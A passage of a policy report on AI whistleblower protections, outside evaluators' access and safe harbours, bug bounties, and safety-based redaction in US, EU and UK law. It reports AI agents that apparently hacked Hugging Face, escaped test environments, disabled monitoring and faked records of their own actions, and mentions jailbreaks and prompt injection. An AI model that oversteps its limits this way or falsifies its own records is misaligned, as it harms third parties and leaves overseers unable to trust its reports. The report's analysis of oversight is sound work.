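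The bill's text requires a failure to respond to a danger, so it is slightly narrower than Sayidali and colleagues' description of it as protecting employees who disclose a danger. If an engineer tells her manager about a danger and the company fires her the same day, it could argue that she had not reported an AI violation because it had not yet had time to respond. She could answer that firing her was not an appropriate response. A court might well agree, but her argument could fail because she gave the warning before the firing. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

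The federal AI whistleblower bill would cover current employees, former employees and independent contractors. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill offers no financial rewards for reporting, unlike the whistleblower program for securities fraud.

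Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, no contract could remove an employee's rights, including one that requires private arbitration before the employee can seek relief. This would deal with part of the problem that departing OpenAI staff faced. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Grassley's office, restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage current and former employees from approaching the government, including Congress. Such agreements could no longer prevent employees from doing so, but could still bar them from criticising the company in a newspaper, because the bill protects only reports to officials and superiors.

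### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have never taken it to require a catastrophe. The best-known case concerns Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling a newspaper that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe. In 2008, the federal appeals court that heard her case set out three factors:

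- how likely the harm is, since a danger that depends on speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify;
- how soon the harm may happen, since a near-term harm is more specific than a distant one;
- how bad the consequences would be.

Chambers eventually won and returned to her post in 2011.

If courts applied these factors to the AI bill, they would probably protect an employee who warned that an agent with a record of escaping its test environment was about to get access to hospital networks. The earlier escapes would show that harm was likely, and the planned access would show that it was near. Courts might not protect an employee who warned that her company's research could lead to human extinction within 20 years, because a judge could easily call that harm speculative and distant, despite its severity.

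The federal standard protects warnings about present failures much better than warnings about the long-term direction of AI, which was one of the concerns of the 2024 letter's signatories. An employee worried about that direction would do best to connect the concern to something the company is doing wrong now, such as ignoring the results of a particular test.

### Gaps in the bill and its prospects

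The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, has compared the bill with best practice elsewhere. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) find that the bill already meets most of what a strong law requires. They identify a few gaps and propose amendments on its material scope, the people it covers, penalties, remedies and reporting channels. They advocate for whistleblowers, so they have no reason to look for ways the bill might go too far.

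The federal bill may not protect employees who report breaches of state AI laws. A company that fails to file an incident report required by California's Senate Bill 53 breaks state law but not federal law, so the failure would not count as an AI violation unless the company had also failed to respond to a danger. An employee in California could rely on the state's own whistleblower law, but a colleague in another state might have no protection for the same report.

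Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. This procedure is quick, but a single senator can block it, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. Senators from both parties blocked several bills that week. The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

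Democrats will then control both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This may not hurt the bill much, since three of its six original sponsors are Democrats, but Grassley will no longer be in the majority.

The same protections could also pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In June 2026, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical text as an amendment to that bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covers them. The defence bill has also run into trouble over military spending and possible action against Iran, and on 17 November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described its future as uncertain.

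The other possible route is a bipartisan draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). It has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Its sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the safety rules for the most capable models went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. One sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

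That package could affect whistleblowers even if its own protections for them were weak. Saxena reports that it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. This would remove the state duties whose violation employees can now report. A new federal duty to report incidents could make up for this, because breaking that duty would violate federal law and so be covered by Grassley's bill. If Congress overrode the state laws without passing whistleblower protections, many employees would be worse off.

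### New York, the EU and the UK

New York's labour law already gives protection close to what the federal bill proposes. Since 2022, it has protected employees who report an activity they reasonably believe "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it is illegal. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. Employees must make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

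According to Sayidali and colleagues, states mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, with New York as the exception. Illinois adopted a similar rule when it amended its whistleblower law in 2025. Two of the three states with frontier AI laws therefore now protect employees who warn of a danger that breaks no law, without requiring that it threaten a minimum number of casualties. California, the third, does not, though many more frontier AI employees work there.

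The EU's Whistleblower Directive mainly covers breaches of law, but this limit matters less in the EU because it has more law on AI. The AI Act applies the directive to infringements of the Act, and it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who believes her company is ignoring such a risk can therefore report a breach of the law. She can also report a breach that is very likely but hasn't happened yet, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

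The directive covers contractors, shareholders, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI considers the Californian act weaker for not protecting family members, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. The EU's AI Office has run a confidential online reporting tool since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but European law would do little to stop her American employer from firing her.

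UK law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to the health or safety of "any individual". The worker must reasonably believe that the danger exists or is likely and that reporting it is in the public interest. If a danger breaks no law, an employee at Google DeepMind's London headquarters could be protected for reporting it even if it threatens only one person, while a colleague in California would be protected only if it threatens more than 50.

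British workers qualify for protection most easily when they tell their employer or an official body on a government list. The UK has no single AI regulator to put on that list, so a worker may struggle to find a listed body able to understand the problem. A consultation on whistleblowing is open until 8 January 2027, so these rules may change.

| Law | Lawful dangers it covers | Who may report | Protection for going public |
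|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | None | Employees | Not expressly |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks only | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Not expressly |
| New York labour law | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Current and former employees, individual contractors | No |
| Federal bill (not in force) | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; weak security around advanced AI | Current and former employees, independent contractors | No |
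| EU directive and AI Act | None directly, but ignoring a systemic risk may breach the Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others with work ties | Yes, for example if the danger is imminent |
| UK law | Danger to any individual's health or safety | Employees and many other workers | Yes, under strict conditions |

### The companies' own policies

A company can promise not to punish employees for warnings that the law does not protect. The value of this promise depends on which concerns it covers and whether outsiders can read it. In 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative led a campaign for the largest developers to publish their whistleblowing policies in full. At the time, only OpenAI had done so.

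OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Staff can report suspected breaches of the law or company policy to managers or through a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In the policy, OpenAI tells staff that their confidentiality agreements don't prevent them from reporting to government agencies. By then, OpenAI had stopped asking most departing staff for non-disparagement agreements and had released most former staff from them.

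Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to a designated officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that discouraged staff from raising safety concerns in public. This second promise goes further than any of the American laws because it covers public criticism, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

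Google's code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff and forbids retaliation against anyone who reports a possible breach of the code, other company policies or the law. Meta's code is similar. Both are general company-wide codes that suit concerns about bribery or harassment better than concerns about what a model might do. xAI's 2025 risk management framework is closer to Anthropic's approach, since it lets employees anonymously report that the company is not following the framework.

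Most of these policies define a reportable concern as a breach of the law or of the company's own rules. An employee who thinks the rules are too weak has no obvious breach to report, even though that warning may be the most important one she could give. For example, if OpenAI's staff had objected to its threshold for calling the police before Tumbler Ridge, they would have been criticising a rule that the company was following.

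Staff at all five companies must still keep commercial information confidential, but they can generally report to the authorities, partly because American securities rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the securities regulator. Speaking publicly is much riskier. In March 2025, an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, to stop promoting a memoir critical of the company, because her severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause. She testified before a Senate subcommittee the following month.

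### The case for a narrow scope

Employers have good reasons to worry about broad protection, the first being trade secrets. A warning about a model may have to describe how the company built it, and those details could be worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign government. If any vague danger justified a disclosure, an employee could take confidential files and call the disclosure a safety report.

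Legislators can reduce this risk by limiting who receives a report, and the federal bill does so by leaving out the press. An official who receives the report has duties of confidentiality and no competing product to sell. But the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the federal immunity for giving trade secrets to the government in confidence covers reports of a suspected violation of law. An employee who reveals a trade secret to explain a danger that breaks no law might therefore have no protection under either statute. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

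Another worry is that employees will often be wrong. Models frequently behave strangely, and someone who sees one odd result may not know that colleagues have already investigated it. A mistaken report can lead to an inquiry that takes up engineers' time and delays a product. The reasonable-belief standard screens out some of these reports. The number of mistaken reports should also stay manageable because an employee, unlike a company with a reporting duty, doesn't risk a fine by not reporting a doubtful case.

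Malicious or opportunistic reports are harder to deal with. An employee who expects to lose her job could file a vague warning first, and the company would then have to prove that it had other grounds for dismissing her. It could probably prove this if it had recorded her poor performance before she filed, but defending the case would still cost money. A narrow scope doesn't prevent this, because under California's present law she could just as easily allege that the company had made a misleading statement about risk.

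Another fair objection is that people who work on AI have strong and conflicting views about how fast to develop it, and some may describe a decision they dislike as a danger. The federal bill makes this problem harder because it also covers dangers to national security. One engineer could report her company's military work as dangerous, while another could report a company's refusal to do such work. Courts would have to use the word "specific" to separate evidence of a danger from a difference of opinion.

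These objections seem to justify limiting where an employee may take a warning more than limiting what it may be about. A confidential report to an official can do a company only modest damage even if it is wrong, but a false accusation in the press can do a lot. British law accordingly makes protection easy to get for reports to the employer or an official body and much harder to get for public statements. DeepMind has operated under those rules since it was founded in 2010, which is some evidence that a company can develop advanced AI while its staff are free to report a danger that threatens only one person.

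Wider protection won't achieve much if the officials who receive a warning have no power to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A covered employee could follow the act exactly and warn of a danger to thousands of people, yet the Attorney General could do little more than pass the warning on. Arnold and Llerena's proposal to let authorities investigate after a serious event would not solve this, because a warning is most useful before the event.

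## What may outside investigators examine and publish?

Outsiders can examine an AI model by testing the public product, by accepting an invitation from the developer, or by using legal powers to demand access. People who test the public product choose their own questions, but they see only what any customer sees. Invited evaluators may see internal records, but the company heavily influences the questions and can remove parts of the answer. Auditors and officials could in principle avoid both problems, though most of the American rules that would allow this are proposals or don't yet apply.

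### Why security research gets more protection

In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing her account.

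Much research on AI models doesn't fit this definition. Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot 1,000 job applications that are identical except for the names, to see whether it ranks women lower. She hasn't broken into anything, and the software is working as its developer built it, so a biased ranking is hard to describe as a security flaw. The same is true if she finds that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. But she may still break the company's terms of service, for example by opening many accounts or asking for content the company forbids.

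Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had suspended the accounts of good-faith researchers without warning or a chance to appeal. Their informal discussions with other researchers suggested that fear of suspension also affected what people studied. Some might test for milder problems because a test for a serious one looks more like abuse. The evidence for this effect is anecdotal, but the incentive is plausible, since a researcher who loses her account can't continue her work.

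Under one proposal, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend the accounts of researchers who do it (a technical safe harbour). Both promises would cover attempts to produce any unwanted behaviour that the company's usage policy normally forbids, whether or not it relates to security. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

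Protecting researchers' accounts is difficult because someone who wants help with a weapon can claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a protected account, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. University vetting would probably work well for academics but badly for journalists and independent hackers.

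Copyright law is another obstacle. American law forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but exempts good-faith security research. Researchers asked for a similar exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice. The office didn't dispute the value of the research, but concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not have changed. The decision left AI researchers without the express protection that security researchers have, but its reasoning supports the view that company terms are the main problem. The office reviews these exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

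*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a larger group again led by Longpre, proposes a standard form for flaw reports, company disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of flaws and include a safe harbour, and a central body to pass each report to every affected developer. The central body matters because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop describes it as extending the protections for security researchers to people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour. It binds only the companies that adopt it. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the scope of each programme still depends on what the company has listed, so a company could adopt the wording and leave its chatbot's answers off the list.

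It is unclear how many large AI developers have adopted the AI safe harbour. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's old disclosure programme, which closed in May 2026, lists the security safe harbour as in force but leaves the entry for the AI safe harbour empty. The programme that replaced it may have different terms.

### What the bug bounties cover

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI also runs a private bounty on biological risks and made it permanent in July. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also focuses on biology. Google's programme is public but excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

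| Programme | Model behaviour that counts | Main exclusions | What participants may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety (public) | Agents that attackers hijack; other agent actions that could plausibly do material harm | Jailbreaks; content-policy breaches with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact | The announcement sets no rule |
| OpenAI, biology (private) | A single prompt that defeats the safeguards on a set of biological questions | Everything else | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
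| Anthropic, biology (by application) | Jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats across many questions | Narrow jailbreaks; other subjects | That the programme exists and that they took part |
| Google, AI (public) | Harmful actions, leaks of sensitive data, help with phishing, model theft | Jailbreaks, prompt injections, alignment issues | Google generally asks for notice before publication |

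Google's AI bug bounty excludes prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text a model will read. This exclusion probably matters less than it seems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists "rogue actions" among the flaws that qualify, and hidden instructions are a common way to cause them.

The public programmes mostly exclude what a model says, and the private ones cover a small part of it and restrict publication. A researcher who finds that a chatbot encourages suicidal teenagers to harm themselves has no clear place to submit the finding for a reward. She could try OpenAI's safety bounty, which considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. There may be no discrete fix for bad advice that depends on the course of a long conversation.

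A company could exclude bias from its bounty and still promise not to suspend someone for testing for it. The companies have a sensible reason not to pay for reports of model safety issues such as bias. OpenAI explained in an older version of its security bounty on Bugcrowd that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google also thinks a reward programme is the wrong way to deal with them, though it encourages people to report them by other means. It is hard to set a price for another example of a bias the company already knows about.

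Some thresholds also exclude flaws that could affect many people. OpenAI requires a hijacking technique to work at least half the time. An attack that works once in ten attempts could still succeed against 100,000 people if an attacker tried it on a million.

The confidentiality terms seem stricter than the danger requires. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak, but a participant may not disclose one without permission even after Anthropic has fixed it. In an earlier round of OpenAI's biology programme, the confidentiality agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Secrecy is reasonable while a jailbreak works, and perhaps afterwards if it might work on other models. But under Anthropic's terms, a participant would need Anthropic's permission even to warn OpenAI about that risk. The central body that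 Longpre's group proposed would help only if these agreements let researchers use it.

### The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry

The best-documented inquiry by invited outsiders followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms. Two METR researchers and one Redwood Research researcher on contract to METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment, but for the analysis it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

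OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is a fair scientific one, though a yes also moves some of the blame from the model to the test.

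All other questions were out of scope, including:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the security breach went;
- how well OpenAI investigated the attack and planned to prevent another.

The inquiry therefore treated safety as a matter of the agents' behavior and left out most of what the company did. Without the missing answers, a California official would still struggle to judge whether OpenAI had to report the attack. METR itself had asked for more in late July. It wanted investigations of serious incidents to establish how an agent's motives arose from its training and deployment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

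The investigators' access improved over time. During the two days on site that were originally planned, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts (records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned), which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back twice, and on the third visit gave them about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simpler and more transparent search. METR believes the final collection covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their shared message board.

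The extra access changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in faking some records of their own actions. That is the strongest public evidence that California's deception category might apply, and an inquiry that ended after two days would have missed it. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting METR back, since it had no obligation to.

METR still couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each set of data. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. METR found that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied.

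### Who could edit the findings?

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could give a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30. METR's private version had more than 100, and METR paraphrased some of those it had to leave out. METR attributes the limit to intellectual property rather than dangerous knowledge.

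METR did get one useful protection: a statement at the front of its report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. If METR had disagreed with an important cut, it could have changed this statement without revealing the missing passage. Other evaluators could do the same with little effort.

The statement can't show how the company influenced the rest of the text. OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions.

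OpenAI published its own account on the same day, at 37 pages to METR's 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope, though readers could easily assume that the two reports confirm each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment helped inform its analysis, and credits CrowdStrike, a security company, with validating key findings.

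A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral body to have editorial independence and the kind of access that American air crash investigators get, guaranteed by law if necessary. METR considers the inquiry an excellent precedent. Both views are defensible, because the terms were generous for a voluntary arrangement but weak compared with those of a crash investigation.

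### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Such evaluators could notice problems that no list of agreed questions would cover. For instance, one at OpenAI might have seen the irregular activity that the company detected in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

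How much the public gains from an outside evaluation depends on what the evaluator may publish. If she needs the company's approval for every report, she may learn a lot but be unable to tell anyone. The terms of the evaluation should also specify what happens when she and the company disagree about whether an event concerns safety. For example, an evaluator with a mandate for "catastrophic risk" might have no right to examine a chatbot's conversations with teenagers.

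She would also have little legal protection. The Institute for Law & AI points out that Senate Bill 53 leaves out evaluation providers, even when they take part in a government investigation. A company rarely needs to do anything as visible as suing evaluators, because it can stop inviting them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

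The Governor's expert panel has recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. That might help someone a company pays to test its models, but it is less likely to help an organisation like METR, which took no payment from OpenAI for the inquiry and may not count as a contractor.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice deals with publication much more clearly than Longpre's proposal, though it is narrower because it covers only systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their released models for systemic risk and publish what they find. The evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as not misusing personal data and following the company's disclosure policy. That policy normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days.

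### Auditors in California and Illinois

California has two new laws on AI auditing. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to implement them faster. According to Random Lengths News, Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

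The two laws would therefore have outside investigators examine different things. An auditor who checks compliance could examine a hiring tool for discrimination that state law forbids. She would have less to examine where the law has no rule, as with most of what a model does during internal tests. An organisation that assesses safety and risk could examine those tests, but only for what it considers a risk.

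A framework and a registry mainly establish who is qualified to audit, and don't by themselves force a developer to open its records. The Governor's panel recommended in November that California require independent testing at all stages of a model's training, development and deployment. The panel also wants the state to license auditors and be able to revoke the licence of one who loses independence or expertise. It suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

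Having the state assign auditors would address the pressure Saurous described better than a code of ethics could, because auditors would no longer have a reason to be lenient in order to win next year's contract. They might still hope to work for the company they audit later. The state would need enough expertise to match auditors to models, and very few organisations can currently evaluate the most advanced models.

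The panel's report covers only catastrophic risk. The panel argues that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later. That may be right, because much of the cost is in setting up secure access and training people. But auditors who specialise in biological weapons won't automatically know how to measure discrimination or a chatbot's effects on a depressed teenager.

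In Illinois, yearly audits of large developers start in 2028. Each developer will choose its own auditor, who will check whether the company followed the safety framework that the company wrote. The auditor can check whether the company monitored agents during tests if the framework includes a promise to do so, but may have no standard for judging this if the framework omits the subject.

### The EU AI Office

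The AI Office has the strongest powers of any body in this section. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, and evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts for this and require access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses can face the same maximum fine as one that fails to report a serious incident.

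Systemic risk is also broader than California's catastrophic risk. It includes large-scale negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, with no fixed minimum number of victims. The office could therefore ask whether a popular chatbot is harming its users' mental health across Europe. A single case of bad advice wouldn't be enough, unless it pointed to a problem in the model that affected many people.

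These powers may not cover the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because the rules apply to models on the European market and OpenAI describes it as an internal prototype that it never intended to release. The office must also protect trade secrets, and it has no general duty to publish its evaluations. It could therefore publish less than METR did, even if it had access to more information.

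### Who should set the limits?

Companies have good reasons to restrict outsiders. The records of an attack may describe unfixed weaknesses, including some in the victim's systems. A working jailbreak for biological questions could help someone make a weapon. Access is itself a risk, because an audit firm that could reach several developers' most advanced models would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. That risk is smaller when investigators work on the company's premises, as METR and Redwood did.

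These are mostly reasons to limit what investigators publish or take away, and much weaker reasons to limit what they may ask. A trusted evaluator can learn how a safeguard failed and publish the fact that it failed without revealing how to defeat it. Privacy is different, because reading a suicidal user's conversations intrudes on that user even if the evaluator publishes nothing. Investigators could still work with the consent of the user or the family, or use test conversations.

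The argument against letting companies set the scope is that they may most want to avoid questions about their own conduct. Judging whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate wouldn't have been dangerous, but METR's answer might have embarrassed the company or helped someone suing it. The obvious reply is that companies invite outsiders voluntarily and will stop if the terms become too demanding. This worry influenced METR's drafting. It is also a good reason for legislators to make access compulsory after serious incidents, because a company that can't refuse an investigation has less power to negotiate the terms.

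American air crash investigations offer a workable division of labour. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts who help the National Transportation Safety Board establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best. They can propose conclusions, but the Board does the analysis and writes the report. Under similar rules, OpenAI's engineers could have explained their data to METR and asked for specific cuts on security grounds, and an independent official would have decided any disputes over those cuts. OpenAI would have had no say over emphasis or tone. The rules would also have to require the company to preserve its logs, as airlines must preserve flight recordings.

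## When can a company cite safety as a reason to withhold information?

California law lets a developer cut passages from the safety documents it must publish if the cuts are necessary to protect "public safety", a term the law doesn't define. New York's law allows cuts on the same ground. The redactions that outsiders have checked so far look mostly reasonable, and companies cited safety for few of them. More information probably goes undisclosed before any redaction, when a company decides that an event isn't reportable or that one of its own safety promises doesn't apply.

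### What California's law keeps from the public

Senate Bill 53 allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company decides which redactions are necessary, and the act has no procedure for challenging them. The Attorney General could sue a large developer for publishing a document that doesn't comply with the act, and could use the lawsuit to demand the full text, but would first need a reason to suspect that the company had redacted too much.

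The company must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as fully as it can without compromising what the redaction protects. If a full explanation would reveal the secret, the company can give a vague one.

A company can also omit information without redacting anything. Large developers have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments, and readers can't tell from a summary whether the company left out a failed test. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The main limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

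The rules are different for documents that go to the state:

| Document | Who decides what to withhold | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports | The company | The text, with a description of any cuts |
| Incident reports | Nobody, because the act exempts whole reports from public-records law | Nothing, unless someone publishes it voluntarily |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | As for incident reports | As for incident reports |
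| Covered employees' reports | As for incident reports | As for incident reports |
| The state's yearly summaries | The state | Anonymised, combined information |

The California Constitution requires legislators to justify any law that limits access to public records. The Legislature justified exempting AI incident reports by saying that they "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or compromise the response to an incident. That is true of some reports, but the exemption covers every report in full, including harmless details such as the date of an incident.

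The state could have protected reports that are dangerous to release without a blanket exemption. California's general public-records law already lets an agency withhold a record if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. The agency would have had to justify withholding each report, and a journalist could have asked a court to review that decision. The blanket exemption saves the agency this work and gives companies more certainty that their reports will stay confidential, which may make them more willing to include sensitive details.

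Companies "may" redact information that would compromise public safety or the other protected interests, but the state "shall not" publish it in the yearly summaries. The act doesn't tell officials to weigh the danger of publishing information against the danger of withholding it, although a warning about a recurring failure might protect more people than it endangers.

Officials can share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies after they "strongly consider" the risks to the same interests. This permission doesn't mention the summaries of risk from internal use, which the Office of Emergency Services must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws limit the sharing of such assessments, because the assessments are perhaps the most likely source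 of information that matters to national security.

### New York and the European Union

New York's redaction rules closely follow California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York officials have more freedom to share incident reports, however, because they "may consider, at [their] discretion" the risks that California officials must strongly consider, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

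The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the state replaced before it took effect, had a narrower safety exemption. Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* reproduces the text, which let a developer redact its safety protocol to protect public safety only "to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks". The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could also see the full protocol on request, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. California's act gives its officials no such right.

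Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests in the information they receive, and to request only what they strictly need. It doesn't allow a company to cut passages before handing a document over. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice must give the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. They publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. European officials should therefore see more than Californian officials do, though the European public may see less than the Californian public.

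### When the company decides that an event doesn't count

When a company redacts a transparency report, readers can at least see that something is missing. Senate Bill 53 requires the company to describe and justify the cut, even if it is one sentence, and to keep the removed text for five years. But if the company decides that an agent's escape was not a critical safety incident, the act doesn't require it to write down its reasons, keep the logs or tell anyone.

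A company can decide honestly whether to withhold information and still get it wrong. The decision requires understanding both the logs and the legal test, and the company's engineers and lawyers may each understand only one of them. The company also has an incentive to stay silent, because a report can lead to a subpoena or a lawsuit, and outsiders will rarely discover that it chose not to report.

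Companies sometimes choose to disclose, though. Mission Local notes that the public learned the details of the attack on Hugging Face from OpenAI and outside investigators, after OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed its part. A Business Insider journalist, cited by The Next Web, suggested a cynical motive. OpenAI could advertise that its unreleased models were frighteningly good at hacking, then take credit for slowing them down. This is speculation, but it shows that companies don't necessarily want secrecy.

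A simple improvement would be to require companies to log borderline decisions. Whenever an agent left its test environment or disabled monitoring, the company would record why it thought the event was or wasn't reportable, and keep the evidence for five years. The state could ask to see the log at any time. Some companies would write poor reasons, but they would have to commit to them before they knew how the incident would turn out.

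### GPT-5.3-Codex and self-written standards

Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but the companies write the frameworks and are the first to interpret them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes the idea behind the act as trusting companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act provides no systematic verification, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A draft of the bill required annual outside audits, but the enacted version does not.

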